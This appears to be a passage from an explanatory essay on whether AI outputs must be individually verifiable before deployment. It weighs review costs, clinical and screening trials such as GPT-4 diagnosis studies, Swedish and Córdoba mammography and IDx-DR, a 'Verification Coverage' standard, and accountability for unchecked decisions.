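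Suppose a system gives a million pieces of medical advice, again with 1% wrong, but the rules about doses, allergies and interactions catch only 20% of the faults. That leaves 8,000 faulty pieces, and reviewers would have to catch 7,000 of them, or 87.5%. They would also have to read almost everything, because nothing marks the faulty advice that passed. At 6 minutes each, that is about 100,000 hours a month, which would take more than 900 people reviewing 25 hours a week each.

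AI can realistically produce very large volumes of formal proofs, of code with thorough tests where a missed bug does little harm, and of data extracted from records that contain totals or other facts to check against. In medicine and policy, machine checks can save reviewers from looking up doses and citations, but the volume still depends on how many specialists there are to review the outputs.

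An organisation can sometimes make work easier to check by changing what it asks for. If a system must quote the source sentence behind each fact it extracts, a computer can search the source for that quote. A hospital could let doctors choose the medicine and dose, and use a system only to convert the dose into a number of tablets. The conversion is simple arithmetic, so a computer can check every one.

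## Should a reliable system be held back because its outputs cannot be checked?

A hospital that strictly applied a verifiability threshold would have to reject a diagnostic system that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors if the doctors couldn't tell which of the system's answers were wrong. The hospital's patients would be worse off. Critics of the threshold can therefore argue that deployment should depend on harm and benefit, and that an organisation should use whatever has the best record, even if nobody can check individual outputs.

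Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues (2026) go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. In their view, people who step in to correct the AI will probably make its results worse. They expect such systems to be ready for some real medical work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). (Vinod Khosla runs an investment firm that backs AI companies.)

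### When review makes results worse

Reviewers can change right answers as well as wrong ones. Let h be the share of right answers that they replace with wrong ones, and suppose they correct every error they detect. Review then reduces the number of wrong answers only if

p × d > (1 − p) × h

With d at 60%, the room for spoiling right answers shrinks quickly as the system improves:

| Error rate (p) | Wrong answers corrected per 1,000 | Share of right answers reviewers can spoil before review does net harm |
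|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.06% |

This exposes a gap in the threshold. The error condition counts the errors that reviewers miss but not the ones they introduce, so a deployment could pass even though review makes its outputs worse. An organisation can close the gap by counting both:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h ≤ r

The test that measures d can also measure h if testers record how many sound outputs reviewers spoil. Review can make results worse. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the people who questioned GPT-3.5 ended up less accurate than the model alone.

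### Doctors with and without a language model

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources such as Google, and the rest had only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources.

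That lead is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points) because it comes from three runs on the same six cases. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's prompt beforehand, while the physicians had to write their own. The trial shows that people can gain little from having access to a good model. It doesn't show that reviewers make a model's answers worse, because the physicians consulted GPT-4 as they saw fit rather than reviewing its answers.

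The surprise led to a second trial with the same cases and scoring. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues set up a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and criticise both. Of the seventy clinicians, some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others answered first and then revised after seeing it.

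| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference in scores between the assisted clinicians and the AI alone was not statistically significant, though the AI's score comes from only 30 answers. So a better-designed workflow can recover most of the performance lost by involving a doctor. But the assisted clinicians showed no benefit over the AI alone, and doctors may have even less to add to newer models.

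Some of the harm seems to have come, unexpectedly, from doctors' mistaken ideas influencing the system meant to correct them. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it saw the clinician's answers first, compared with 3% when it went first.

Neither trial reports how many of the AI's wrong answers the clinicians caught. Other results vary widely. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite reviews in which clinicians with language models did better on average than those without.

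### Screening without a reader

Breast screening offers stronger evidence because it involves real patients. In the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, which found more cancers with 44% less reading, AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

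That difference could be chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, the margin set for the trial. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms were equally common. But at least one radiologist still read each scan, and in ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, Jessie Gommers says the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

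A study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, tested a screening strategy in which no radiologist reads most scans. AI cleared the scans it rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading, and cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also recalled more women for further tests, 55 per 1,000 instead of 48.

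Every scan in Córdoba also went through standard double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, says in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that neither the software's FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. England has just launched a larger trial of AI-assisted screening, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

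American regulators have already accepted autonomous screening for another disease. Diabetes can damage the retina, and many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that uses photographs of the retina to determine whether a patient should see an eye specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and no clinician has to read them. In the trial behind that decision, staff photographed the eyes of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and an expert centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The software correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

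If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, software this accurate will refer 87 of them to a specialist and miss 13. It will also refer about 90 people without it. A doctor at the clinic who isn't trained to read retinal images could do little to improve these results.

Eye screening is a good argument against reviewing every output, but it doesn't show that an organisation can do without people who recognise errors, because the trial depended on specialists who could read the images. The threshold also allows a system to run without review if its error rate is below the tolerated rate r. The two sides disagree about what kind of evidence can establish the system's error rate.

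### Can a record justify trust in a process nobody understands?

The philosophical version of the objection draws on reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to this view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can know what they see without knowing how vision works.

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step, and called their view computational reliabilism. They proposed four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: formal testing of the software, checks that its results hold up when conditions vary, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended the argument to medical AI. They added that whether a doctor should act on a result depends on what the patient values,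 as well as on whether there is good reason to trust the result.

The main difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is deciding which process produced a result. A single mammogram result could be attributed to "this software", "this software on images from this scanner" or "this software on young women since the last update", and each process may have a different success rate. In Córdoba, for example, the AI strategy raised cancer detection on ordinary digital mammograms but not on three-dimensional scans.

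### Authority to deploy without opening the box

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat an explanation of a model's inner workings as the decisive condition for using it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability, and the power to withdraw a licence.

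They add that understanding a model may not be enough to control it. They cite a clinical study in which the model's internal activity revealed hazards better than its answers did, by 53 points. They also argue that authority should cover one use at a time, because ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment with management consultants, AI improved work on many tasks, but on one beyond its ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who didn't.

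Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage, with six components:

| Component | What it asks | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much real use falls within the authorised task? | Share of logged queries inside the declared scope |
| Verifier Strength | Is there a way to check outputs? | Whether each output has a check, and how accurate evaluators remain as the model approaches their ability |
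| Monitoring Maturity | Would anyone notice failures or drift after release? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
| Accountability Clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented appeal route, with response times and results |
| Revocation Readiness | What would lead to withdrawal? | Limits set in advance, a named decision-maker, and the time taken to act |

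Each component scores 1 or 0, and a single 0 on a required component blocks authorisation. Strong monitoring, for example, can't make up for the lack of an appeal route. Even if a deployment scores 1 on every component, the responsible institution still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

This challenges the verifiability threshold less than it first appears to, because explaining a model is different from checking its output. A person can check a sum without knowing how the calculator works. Verifier Strength even keeps an ambiguous form of the threshold. Konrad and colleagues count clinical trials as a type of verifier, which suggests that eye-screening software would pass. But their suggested measure is whether each output has a check, and by that measure the software might not pass.

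The standard also does not set an acceptable error rate. A company could score 1 for monitoring by having a good plan, whatever it later finds, so an organisation would still need to set its own.

The monitoring requirement would be demanding in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the FDA. The documents for only 62 of them (9.0%) included a prospective study of performance after release, the kind of study that would show whether a good trial result lasts.

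### What a good record leaves open

A record needs measurable outcomes, preferably soon. The Swedish trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. In that trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a programme that screens two million women a year would find about 2,800 fewer cancers each year it went without AI, although some of those cancers might never have caused harm. A regulator could reasonably allow AI with one human reader based on the early results, and wait for the later ones before removing that reader.

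A system's record can leave out some outcomes. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so its record covers only the people it accepted. Studies can also measure something other than the outcome that matters. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies to the JAMA essay that much of the essay's evidence concerns steps in care, such as making a diagnosis, and often comes from simulated patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't affect how often treatment failed. Goh's and Everett's trials have the same weakness because they scored written answers.

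Like an audit sample, a track record may also not carry over to new inputs or a new version of the model. IDx-DR avoided much of this problem because the FDA authorised fixed software for use with one type of camera, on adults not previously diagnosed with the eye disease. A general-purpose language model has no such limits. Both diagnostic trials used GPT-4, an older model, so their results may not apply to current ones.

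Rare, severe failures may not appear in a system's record. Even a study as large as Córdoba's would probably contain no example of a fault that affects one scan in 100,000. Defenders of the record can rightly answer that reviewers often miss rare errors too, but anyone would notice some of these failures, such as a report about the wrong patient. A radiologist's blind spot also affects only that radiologist's patients, whereas a bad software update can affect every hospital that installs it on the same day. Even a system with an excellent record should therefore reach hospitals in stages.

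A more accurate system can also cause more serious failures in total if volume grows fast enough, as Naito points out. Whether this counts against a system depends on what the extra volume brings. Suppose a region has 5,000 people with diabetes, 500 of whom have eye disease. Specialists can screen 1,000 people a year and miss 10% of cases, while software can screen everyone and misses 13%:

| | People screened | Cases missed at screening | Cases never screened | Total undetected |
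|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| Software | 5,000 | 65 | 0 | 65 |

Missed diagnoses rise more than sixfold, but far fewer people go blind without warning. Naito's point is much stronger for patents or court filings, where people may benefit from submitting more while the errors harm someone else.

### Who answers for a decision nobody checked?

A common reason for keeping a human reviewer is that people harmed by a decision need someone to answer for it. According to a summary of the JAMA essay by epocrates, a medical reference service, regulation and liability rules still assume a supervising human, and payment systems have no category for care without a clinician.

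But a reviewer who can't check the output is a poor choice to hold responsible for it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer takes the blame for the system's failure without having had real control over it, and the company that built or chose the system avoids it. Konrad and colleagues risk putting people in this position. When nobody can verify the work, they would forbid autonomous use but still allow AI to advise "a named accountable human", who would be equally unable to tell whether the advice was right.

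Someone can be accountable for a system without reviewing each output. The maker or the hospital can accept liability for the system's decisions, as the company behind IDx-DR has said it does, which puts the cost of errors on whoever can reduce them. But compensation is not enough for some decisions. Someone refused a loan or a job may want to know why and to challenge the reason. American credit law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, so in lending, at least, someone must be able to examine the individual case when the applicant asks.

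### Which condition suits which task?

A proven record is the better condition when outcomes appear quickly, errors are reversible and the task stays the same. A verifiability threshold is better when outcomes are slow or hidden, errors do lasting harm, or each case differs from the last, provided that reviewers can in fact find the errors. Many tasks fall between the two, and the following placements are judgements:

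| Task | How soon errors show | Can people undo them? | Is the task stable? | Condition that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | At once, if experts grade a sample | Often, at the next yearly screening | Yes, with fixed software and cameras | Record |
| Breast screening | Up to two years or more | Often not | Partly, since software and scanners change | Record, with a human reader until follow-up is complete |
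| Loan decisions | Months or years, and never for refusals | Partly, through appeal | No, because the economy changes | Record, plus reasons and appeal |
| Court briefs | Only if someone looks | Sometimes | No, each case differs | Verifiability threshold |
| Advice on a one-off policy | Years, if ever | Rarely | No | Neither, so people should not rely on the AI's conclusion |

An organisation can also move from one condition to the other. Reviewers who pass a threshold test produce reliable verdicts on real cases, and those verdicts, corrected for the errors reviewers miss, become the system's record. Once there are enough verdicts to show that the error rate is below r, the organisation can audit a sample instead of reviewing every output. Utah's prescription pilot follows this path, but it has not tested its physicians. The organisation should keep some reviewers, because if the supplier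 replaces the model, the old record no longer applies and the organisation will need reviewers again until it has built a new one.
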